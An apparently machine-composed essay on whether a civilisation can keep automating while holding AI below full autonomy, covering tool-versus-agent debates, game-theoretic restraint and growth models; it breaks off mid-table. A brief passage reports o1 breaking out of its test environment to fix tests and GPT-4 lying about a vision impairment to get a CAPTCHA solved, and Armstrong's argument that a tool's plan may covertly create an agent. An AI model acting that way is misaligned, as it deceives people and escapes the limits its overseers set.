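# Whether a civilisation can keep automating and stay stably below full AI autonomy

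## What would count as a stable stop short of full autonomy

For most of its history, automation has transferred tasks from people to machines one at a time. A loom wove cloth and an autopilot held a heading, while people decided what cloth to weave and where to fly. AI companies now build general-purpose systems that plan and carry out long chains of actions, and several aim to build systems that could do so in every field of work. A civilisation might stop short of that by continuing to automate particular functions, even with very capable AI, but never building or deploying systems that act independently across all domains. Supporters of this course usually say they prefer *tool AI*, which informs or assists people who decide and act, to *agent AI*, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

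Whether such a state could last is a separate question from whether it would be good. It might not last because a firm could earn more by going further, a government could fear that a rival already has, or an agency responsible for the limit could lose the means or the will to enforce it. Economists, game theorists and historians have produced evidence on parts of this question, often without considering AI autonomy, but their results are hard to compare without fixed definitions of a few terms.

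### The automation share and the autonomy of systems

The *automation share* is the fraction of tasks in a firm or an economy that machines do. *Autonomy* is a property of a particular system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement.

An insurer's work might consist of 100 kinds of task, of which software does 30 this year and 90 ten years later. By then, one program reads claims, another estimates damage, and others draft letters and check for fraud. The automation share has tripled, but each program does only its own job and a clerk still authorises every payment. A competitor might automate only 20 tasks but give them all to a single general agent that decides the order of its work, writes to customers and pays them. The competitor's system would be far more autonomous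 despite its much lower automation share.

Some forecasters expect the same divergence across whole economies. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that AI could automate even AI research, to the point of explosive progress, with no general-purpose agent in charge. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent fully autonomous general systems from being built. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that even if they succeed, AI will probably displace labour on a large scale over a period of years.

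Developers can also vary a system's autonomy without changing its capability or anything else about it. Feng and colleagues imagine asking the same model, with the same software tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an *operator*, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. As a *consultant*, the user only comments on a plan that the agent writes and carries out. With still more autonomy for the agent, the user becomes an *approver* and finally an *observer*.

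Usage data suggest that people do hold AI systems below what they could do, but that the gap is not fixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default waits for approval of each action. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, uninterrupted runs at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it, and growing trust is probably part of the cause. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic concedes. Still, a gap that users close as they get used to a system is only temporary, so a civilisation that meant to stop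 short of full autonomy would need a firmer limit.

The share of tasks automated and the autonomy of the machines are not fully independent. Approving a payment is itself a task, and so is deciding what to work on. If machines did every task, no person would be approving anything, and the machines taken together would be fully autonomous. A society that limits autonomy therefore keeps some tasks for people, however few, but it could also keep tasks for people without limiting autonomy. Economic models almost always track the share, and a model in which automation halts at 70 per cent of tasks doesn't show whether people control the machines doing that 70 per cent.

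### Where the threshold lies

The *autonomy threshold* is the level of independent, general-purpose action by AI systems that a civilisation would have to stay below. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) places this threshold where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence occur together in one system. He intends this definition as a basis for law, and it is concrete enough to apply.

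In his terms, a system has strong autonomy if it performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks nobody specifically trained the system for, and a real ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has this, while AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does not. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold meets this standard, unlike GPT-4.

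Because the definition requires autonomy, generality and high capability together, a civilisation could stay below the threshold by leaving out any one of them. It could build general experts that only answer questions, or autonomous specialists such as self-driving cars. It could also allow general agents that act freely but are mediocre at most things, though these would move closer to the threshold with every improvement in the underlying models.

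The height of the threshold is less settled. Aguirre reserves the term full artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level. His three conditions are weaker. A general-purpose model of 2026 that completes long programming jobs by itself plausibly meets all three, yet may fall well short of full AGI. In a January 2026 issue of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a similar dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Cotra and others disagreed. Such disputes are hard to settle under OpenAI's definition because it combines a condition on autonomy with one on the share of work. The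 threshold matters in practice because, if it is low, a civilisation would already have to withdraw systems from use, rather than only decline to build the next ones.

### Whether there is a line to hold

Many researchers doubt that any line separates tools from agents. Lassiter and Bent surveyed the literature for *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and found no standard definition of an AI agent. They replace the yes-or-no question with five dimensions along which a system can be more or less agentic. Mitchell and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), though they oppose building systems at the fully autonomous end. Aguirre agrees that his own categories are points on continuous spectra.

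Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make an arbitrary choice before testing for any of these four properties. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the description of a system whose goal is 20 degrees, and dismissing that goal as meaningless requires a principle that does not come from the thermostat's behaviour. The choice of boundary causes the most trouble for a limit on AI. Aguirre would permit a general and highly capable system made of components that are each far from AGI, provided people strictly control it. An inspector who drew the boundary around each component of such a system would find only tools, but might find an agent by drawing it around the whole.

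Two papers try to restore a line between agents and other systems. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. A necessary condition like this could show that some systems are not agents, but could not show that any system is one. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises the EU's AI Act and the American standards body NIST for speaking of "varying levels of autonomy". It finds an architectural break between a chat model that produces text and a system that calls other software to act. That difference is real and an engineer can check for it, but it is far too low to serve as the threshold, because a program that sends meeting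 reminders would count as an agent, and because developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding a software wrapper.

Although autonomy is continuous, a limit on it could rest on a conventional mark, as speed limits and drinking ages do, so long as everyone bound by it can observe the same thing. But continuity does create a risk of creep. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a patient attached to a device that delivers electric current, who is paid each time he turns it up one setting. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each turn looks rational, but eventually he is in so much pain that he would give up all the money to return to the start. A society that lengthens its agents' unsupervised runs by a few minutes at a time, or widens their permissions by one category a month, may likewise pass any sensible threshold without any single step seeming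 to cross it.

### What shape a lasting state could take

In the simplest stable state, the share of tasks that machines do is fixed, for example at 60 per cent both today and a century from now. A state can also be stable if the share rises towards a ceiling, for example from 60 per cent to 75 and then 79, with a ceiling of 80.

The share of tasks that are automated could also keep rising forever without reaching 100 per cent. Suppose people do 40 per cent of tasks now and the figure halves every generation, to 20 per cent, then 10, then 5. If the tasks that remain are *essential*, meaning that production collapses without them, people could keep an important place in an economy where machines do nearly everything. Whether they also keep a steady share of income depends on how fast the value of those tasks rises as their number falls.

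Reserving some work permanently for people limits AI autonomy only if that work includes the decisions that matter and people have time to make them. A reviewer with an eight-hour day can give nearly five minutes to each of 100 decisions, but less than a third of a second to each of 100,000. An economy could therefore have people approve every decision and still have crossed the threshold in substance. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some form in 87 per cent of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent on the most complex. The company suggests that this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

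### What could hold it in place

People might stay below the threshold because more autonomy would bring them nothing they value. They might want to go further but find that nobody gains by going first. Or someone might enforce the limit against parties who would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the differences between these cases precise.

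In a simple game, two players, which could be firms or states, each decide whether to hold below the threshold or cross it. If both hold, each receives 3. If one crosses alone, it receives 4 and the other receives 1. If both cross, each receives 2. Crossing is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the other player holds, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player crosses. Both players therefore cross and receive 2 each, although each would have received 3 if both had held. This is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A game in which dominant strategies lead to a result worse for everyone than joint restraint is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the first at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford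 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

Now suppose that any crossing harms everyone, through accidents or loss of control, so that both players lose 2 whenever at least one of them crosses. The table compares this case with a variant in which only players that cross lose 2.

| Outcome | Original game | Shared loss of 2 | Loss of 2 to each crosser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
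| One crosses | 4 for the crosser, 1 for the holder | 2 for the crosser, −1 for the holder | 2 for the crosser, 1 for the holder |
| Both cross | 2 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The shared loss produces an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt. Holding is now the best reply to holding, since 3 is more than 2, and crossing remains the best reply to crossing, since 0 is more than −1. Both players holding and both players crossing are therefore Nash equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the other player holds with probability p, holding yields 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and crossing yields 2p. Holding is at least as good as crossing when 4p − 1 ≥ 2p, or p ≥ 1/2.

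For a shared loss of any size L, the same steps give the condition p ≥ 1/L. A loss of 4 lowers the required confidence to one quarter, and a loss below 1 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. If a rival has certainly crossed, holding is not the best reply however large the shared loss, because the harm already falls on both players. Beliefs about L matter as much as its true size. A player convinced that its own system is safe will put L near zero and cross, and a more worried rival that foresees this will do best to cross as well. Much of the disagreement over whether rivals could hold back is about whether they would share an estimate of the danger.

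In the table's last column, by contrast, only a player who crosses loses the 2 points. Holding then beats crossing by 1 whatever the other player does, so restraint is the dominant strategy. The 2 points could stand for distaste, if customers or voters dislike autonomous systems enough, or for a fine. The payoffs are the same, but distaste and fines fail in different ways. Distaste can fade, and would if agents proved far more useful than their limited competitors, as the essayist Gwern Branwen expects. A fine works only if someone detects the breach. In this example, the probability of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed 1, so if inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must be above 4.

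Restraint can be stable even in the original prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that when play has no known end, it is an equilibrium for each side to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. With the payoffs above, a breach gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so there is no expected net gain if the chance of another round is at least one half. The threat deters only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out, and there would be none if crossing the threshold gave one side a decisive and permanent advantage.

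*Evolutionary stability* is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium because it also covers what happens after a few participants make a mistake or try something new. It applies to large populations in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation or survival, and it requires that a small number of variants entering the population cannot spread. A strategy passes if it earns more against itself than any variant earns against it. It also passes if the two tie there and it earns more against the variant than the variant earns against itself. A Nash equilibrium can fail this test. In one game from the encyclopedia's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), everyone earns 1, a lone newcomer with a different strategy also earns 1, and two newcomers who meet earn 2 each. Firms would be in a similar position if fully autonomous systems gained them nothing in dealings with ordinary firms but saved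 time and money in dealings with one another. No firm would have a reason to adopt full autonomy alone, but restraint could still erode once a few had done so by accident.

The same reasoning shows whether a population returns to holding after some parties cross, if many parties meet in random pairs and copy whoever does better. With the payoffs of the original game, crossers always earn 1 more than holders, so a single crosser is enough to lead everyone to cross. With the shared loss, holders earn more as long as they make up more than half the population, so imitation brings crossers back if a tenth of the parties cross, but leads everyone to cross if six tenths do. In both games, a population that has never contained a crosser keeps holding because there is no crosser to copy, so a long record of restraint is weak evidence of stability. Recovery also requires that parties can go back after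 crossing. Aguirre doubts that they often could, because he thinks a capability is exceedingly difficult to withdraw once developers have deployed it and others have acquired it.

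## The argument that limited tools lose out to autonomous agents

The oldest argument against a lasting stop is that restraint always puts whoever practises it at a disadvantage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that work towards superhuman AI would continue even if every government understood the danger and lived in fear of it. Each advance in automation, he wrote, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it only lets somebody else get it first. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would make it less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the unrestricted system.

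Later writers filled in the reasoning. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Systems that act on their own do some valuable work better, faster or more cheaply than systems that only advise people.
2. A firm or state that uses them therefore gains on those that do not.
3. At least one firm or state is willing to take that gain, and nobody can stop it.
4. The others must then follow, or accept a lasting loss of income, market share or security.

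The premises must also hold at every level of autonomy up to the threshold for the argument to show that no stopping point lasts. If greater autonomy stopped bringing an advantage at some level below the threshold, a civilisation could stay at that level.

Vinge asserts, without showing it, that nobody could stop a determined developer. If all governments fear the same catastrophe, they are in an assurance game, where each does best to hold back if the others do. For progress to continue anyway, some party must not fear the catastrophe, must expect others not to hold back, or must be able to work unobserved. The later debate over tools and agents mostly concerns a different premise, that agents have an advantage over tools.

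### How little separates a tool from an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group studying the dangers of superhuman AI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post from that year, reproduces the passage. He used Google Maps as his model of a safer AI. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore.

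Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then reports the result in a form that people can examine, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating from acting, so he expected that even a general AI could run as a tool. He thought it would be extraordinarily useful in that form and far safer than an agent.

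The same description shows how easily a tool could become an agent, since a programmer who can replace the action with a report can also put the action back. Karnofsky sketched an orderly way to do this, in which a tool that needed more data would propose how to collect it, and people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once these had proved reliable. Experienced users of Claude Code do much the same when they switch on automatic approval.

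Karnofsky also considered the objection that teams racing for power would choose agents anyway. He answered that society would then need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. So he defended tools as possible and safe, but relied on enforcement to keep them in use.

### People as the slowest step

Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents beat tools by acting better and by becoming more intelligent. He calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium".

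The first half of Gwern's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If people account for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, improving the machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. In his example, if a person causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed.

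If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, removing them speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − h), which grows as the machine gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check makes the process about 11 per cent faster. If the program later needs only one second, the check takes up 60 of the 61 seconds, and dropping it makes the process 61 times as fast. The check still takes a minute, but the owner now has a much stronger reason to drop it.

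People can also make the results worse. Vinge had suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments to see whether a person could improve on a strong program. In Gwern's account, grandmasters on such teams chose most of the moves in the late 1990s and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to several programs and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. People therefore clearly improved on the machine's play for only about a decade. That period could last much longer in medicine or diplomacy, where the rules are not fixed and nobody can replay a decision millions of times.

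Amdahl's law also gives less reason to remove people when another part of the process is slower. If an AI system proposes a drug and doctors then spend years testing it, a week of human deliberation adds little to the total time. Growth models in which the weakest link limits output extend this point to whole economies. Where decisions do not depend on one another, an organisation can hire more reviewers, which raises its wage bill but causes little delay. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in fields such as trading and air combat, where a rival can do harm simply by acting faster.

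Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he adds that the pressure to adopt them will never go away. This is a weaker claim than instability, because a civilisation could resist constant pressure for as long as it maintained its restraints.

### Services in place of a general agent

Drexler disputes the premise that general agents have much to offer. His *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a world of AI services, which the reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as systems that deliver bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program fits this definition, unlike a system that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely.

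In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could write special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy. Drexler answers that developing new services is itself a service, so as AI takes over more of that development, the services come to cover nearly every task, including AI research.

Drexler also answers the objection that people are too slow, arguing that they can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fast inner loop without taking part in the loop itself. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. That is plausible as far as speed goes, because strategic decisions are few and slow compared with financial trades. But AI systems might come to make better strategic decisions than people do, just as they already choose better chess moves. People who kept those decisions for themselves would then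 be at a disadvantage even when they had plenty of time.

Even if Drexler is right about the incentives, they would not stop someone who wants an agent for its own sake. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful but easier to build, and he lists among the risks of AI services that they could help people build dangerous agents. Language models have since weakened one part of his case, because a single model can now do work that he expected many specialised systems to share. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably develop them, but he still saw no persuasive argument that they were more valuable.

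### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

The second half of Gwern's argument is that a system which chooses its own data, computations and experiments will learn better than one that passively receives them. If he is right, agents would have better judgement than tools as well as being faster, so a civilisation could not keep tools for the work that needs the best judgement.

A simple example shows the benefit of choosing data. A program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a material changes from safe to unsafe. If it learns from tests at random points, it needs roughly 1/ε tests to locate the boundary to within ε, or about 1,000 for an accuracy of one thousandth. If it chooses each point, it can test the middle of the remaining interval and halve the uncertainty every time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) tests, or about ten. Gwern reports theoretical results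 of this form and many practical cases in which neural networks benefit from choosing which parts of an input to study, how long to compute, or which examples to train on.

Some of his cases involve action in an environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and trying positions that no human game contained. Passive data may also not be enough for a robot arm learning to grip objects. Random movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a record of them contains almost nothing to learn from, but a system that tests and refines its best attempt makes progress.

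Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to make up for losses from exploring. It also covers only performance. An owner who has to pay for an agent's accidents, or who cannot be sure it will refrain from acting, may do better with a system that cannot act.

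Most of Gwern's examples also involve a kind of agency that no plausible threshold would forbid. A network that selects which part of a photograph to examine does nothing in the outside world. AlphaGo learned by acting only on a simulated board, and its owner could use the finished program purely to advise human players. A limit on autonomous action would therefore leave many of these gains available to tools. The exceptions are skills that a system can learn only by acting freely in the real world, such as running a company, which developers may not be able to simulate well.

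The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions how much of a system's intelligence comes from acting. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks that training a large model to predict static data is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. He says that prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and that a little further training turned the result into a chatbot. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, so that proportion no longer describes the best systems. Barak's point also suggests that it would be hard to stop at tools, because if most of the computation needed for an agent goes into training a predictor, anyone who has a good predictor can turn it into an agent with little more.

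In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to be trustworthy and safe by design. It would help human researchers speed up science, including AI safety research. It could also get much of the benefit of choosing its own data by proposing experiments for a person to approve, since an experiment that takes days leaves ample time for approval.

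With a good Scientist AI, people would give up less by not building agents. Agents would still have an advantage in fast or hands-on work, and Bengio and his colleagues do not assume that everyone would hold back. They also want to use the system as a guardrail on agents that others build despite the risks.

### When the best plan uses the tool as an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, gives a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to let the tool pursue it as an agent, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect,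 or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

The argument assumes only that the tool searches thoroughly for good plans, so the word "want" in the title is misleading. A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that never stopped. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop ends the tool's search but does not restrict what the plan contains. The owner could forbid plans that rely on autonomous AI, but would have to recognise the disguised ones. Armstrong calls his argument "somewhat weaker" and admits that he does not know how far it extends beyond toy cases.

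As long as the tool does not deceive its owner, a person still has to accept the plan, so the argument depends on the same incentives as Gwern's. But a civilisation could not rely on people failing to notice how useful an agent would be, because they would keep seeing it in their own tools' output.

### What developers have built since 2023

Developers have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples and attributes the trend to user demand and investor enthusiasm. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to AI agents, and Google announced one that learns a task from a single demonstration. In July 2025 two OpenAI researchers said they had used the company's latest agent to train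 a better version of itself. The evaluation group METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was growing exponentially.

This record supports the premise that agents are worth more than tools for a good deal of work, and the suspicion that developers can quickly turn a predictor into an agent. It is much weaker evidence about whether a limit on autonomy could hold, because agents spread in markets where no law set a general limit. Agents also have not replaced supervised use, even among experienced users of Claude Code.

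*If Anyone Builds It* also claims that training for effectiveness produces agent-like behaviour whether or not developers intend it. During testing, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests, and GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. If the claim is right, a developer could cross the threshold by accident. But people had given both models a task and some means of acting on it, so the examples do not show that a system built only to predict or explain would do the same.

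### The size of the incentive

An advantage for agents could be real and still be too small to overcome a law or a taboo. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, estimates its size with a model of economic growth from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and multiply. Output Y in the two worlds is:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)
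- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The number of people grows slowly regardless of investment, but N rises with the stock of computing hardware, so investment in Agent World can increase the supply of labour. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices also increase the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports.

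In research, too, tools make each human between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive, while agents are additional researchers, each doing the work of between 1 and 20 people. In both worlds new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed research workforce makes slower and slower progress.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, no-AI economy = 1 | Mean GDP in 2045, Tool World = 1 |
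|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large on average, although the study's text also gives the ratio as three and as nearly four. A minority of simulations with explosive growth raises this average, and the ratio in a typical simulation is smaller. Compounded over 20 years, the median growth rates make Agent World only about 1.65 times as large, and even the mean rates give a ratio of only about 2.1.

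Tool World grows faster in about 2 per cent of simulations, by roughly 0.1 points a year. This happens when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. It is partly because the model's research equation for Agent World omits the boost that tools give human researchers. If people in Agent World could use AI as a tool whenever agents were not worthwhile, as they can in Gwern's proof, some of these cases would probably disappear.

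In the simulations, partial automation also brings little benefit. Growth improves only slightly where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they make up at least 90 per cent, the growth advantage by 2045 exceeds 15 percentage points a year, and the study elsewhere gives figures of 25 or 30. A society that stopped early might therefore have little incentive to take the next small step, even though going all the way would bring a large gain. But the simulations with the most agents are also those where the sampled agents were cheap and capable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agents' share.

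Much of the gap comes from two assumptions. The first is that agents are safe and do what people intend. The second is that humans remain a bottleneck in Tool World, which is defined so that even the best tools can at most nearly double a human researcher's output. Drexler's services, which would automate research without a general agent, fit neither world. Moving from Tool World to Agent World raises both the automation share and the autonomy of AI systems, so the 3.8 points measure the value of replacing human labour at least as much as the value of autonomy.

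Sytsma also calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest bar, given that the danger might include human extinction. A planner could therefore reject agents despite the lost growth, but only if they took that danger seriously.

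That planner governs a single economy without rivals. The study does not model a country that holds back while another goes ahead, or a firm that keeps the profits from agents while others bear part of the risk. It also assumes that agents can fully replace human workers. If some human work remained essential, Agent World would grow more slowly, because the number of people would limit its output as well.

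## Growth models: when automation stops by itself and when it does not

In Sytsma's comparison for RAND, agents can take over any work that people do. In other economic models, people keep some work for a very long time, or forever, even if no law reserves it for them. In some of these models, automation makes labour so cheap that firms lose the incentive to automate further. In others, machines still do a few tasks badly, and those tasks limit what the whole economy can produce.

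### How automation can discourage more automation

Nearly all this work uses a *task model*, which treats production as a long list of tasks. Labour can do all of them, capital (machines and software) can do some, and firms choose whichever is cheaper for each. Suppose a machine rents for $10 an hour and completes one unit an hour of any task it can do, while a worker earns $20 an hour. On tasks where the worker also completes one unit an hour, the machine costs half as much. On tasks where the worker completes four, labour costs $5 a unit, so the worker keeps the job.

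Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, add a flow of new tasks to this model. They order tasks from oldest to newest and assume that workers are more productive at newer tasks, while machines are equally productive at all tasks. Each new task replaces the oldest one, so the number in use stays constant. Scientists can either invent a machine for the oldest task that people still do or invent a new task for people. The share of tasks that people do, n, falls with automation and rises with new tasks.

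Market forces can keep these two kinds of invention in balance. Suppose the wage is $20 an hour, a machine makes a unit for $10, and machines already do every task at which a worker completes less than 1.25 units an hour. Labour in the next task costs $16 a unit, so automating it saves $6. A newly invented task at which a worker completes four units an hour costs $5 a unit and replaces one that a machine did for $10, so it saves $5. A burst of inventions then extends automation to tasks at which a worker completes 1.6 units an hour. The economy is richer and the wage rises to, say, $22, while savers add machines until the rent is back at $10. Labour in the next task now costs $13.75 a unit, so automating it saves $3.75, while the saving from a new task falls only to $4.50. Scientists now earn more by inventing work for people, and n recovers.

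The result is a stable *balanced growth path*, on which the economy grows steadily while n and labour's share of income stay constant. The path is stable only if the reward for automating falls faster than the reward for inventing new tasks as n falls. In the model this happens if scientists are good enough at automating compared with inventing tasks. Otherwise there may be several balanced paths, or one on which nobody automates. A temporary burst of automation reverses itself, but a permanent improvement in scientists' ability to automate moves the economy to a new balanced path with lower n, lower employment and a lower labour share.

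Some evidence suggests that new tasks matter on the necessary scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the faster growth of occupations with many new job titles accounts for about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. This shows that new work appeared alongside automation, but not that cheaper labour caused it.

### When the balance fails

In the same model, machines can also end up doing everything. In the long run, savers add capital until its rent just repays them for waiting (ρ), for wear (δ) and for the expected growth of their incomes (θg). If these come to 3, 5 and 2 per cent, the annual rent settles at 10 per cent of the capital's value. Suppose that in an economy run entirely by machines, a unit of capital produces B units of output a year. If B exceeds ρ + δ + θg, which is 0.10 in this example, capital stays so cheap relative to wages that machines undercut people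 even in the newest tasks. Inventing work for people is then unprofitable, so n stays at zero and labour's share of income vanishes.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "horse equilibrium", after the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with the horses that engines replaced. They note that a large rise in B, or more patient savers, could move an economy from the self-correcting region to this equilibrium. Much better AI could plausibly cause such a rise in B, so the stability they find protects against small shocks but not necessarily against one this large.

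Stability also depends on patent rules. In the main model, an inventor who automates a task must compensate the owner of the technology it replaces. The inventor therefore gains only the difference in cost between labour and capital, which shrinks as automation advances. If inventors owe no compensation, they care about the total revenue from a machine instead. Further automation then raises the reward for automating, because new tasks displace machines less often. Without other changes to the model, every stable path leads to either full automation or none. Stable partial automation is possible again only if automation becomes harder as it approaches the newest tasks.

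The model's most important assumption is that people have an advantage in new tasks. If AI could do every task as soon as it was invented, people might still keep some tasks because they cost less than machines. When the long-run rent is above B, people keep the newest tasks, even if machines can do them, because an hour of labour produces the most there. This still depends on machines being no better at new tasks than at old ones. If AI's productivity rose from older to newer tasks as fast as people's does, people could find work only at a wage that made them as cheap as a machine.

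Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs only recombine small mental operations that people have always performed, which is a reason to expect that AI could do the new tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output to ask for, writing the request, reading the answer, judging it and perhaps trying again. A system that could do each of these operations could also do the next job that combined them. On this view, past automation created work for people because past machines could do only some of the operations.

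### Weak links

Even without new tasks, the work that machines cannot do may become more valuable as they do more of the rest. The size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are *weak links*, meaning that each is essential because no amount of another can replace it.

With two tasks and σ = 1/2, for instance, output can be written as 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each. One unit of each gives an output of 0.5. If machines increase a to ten units while b stays at one, output rises to 0.91, and no further increase in a can raise it above 1. The plentiful task becomes so cheap that its share of income falls from 50 to 9 per cent, and the people who do the other task receive the remaining 91 per cent.

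Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same logic to calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. With σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. The table applies the formula to software and to work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate at half of all labour.

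| Work with unlimited output | Share of GDP now | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
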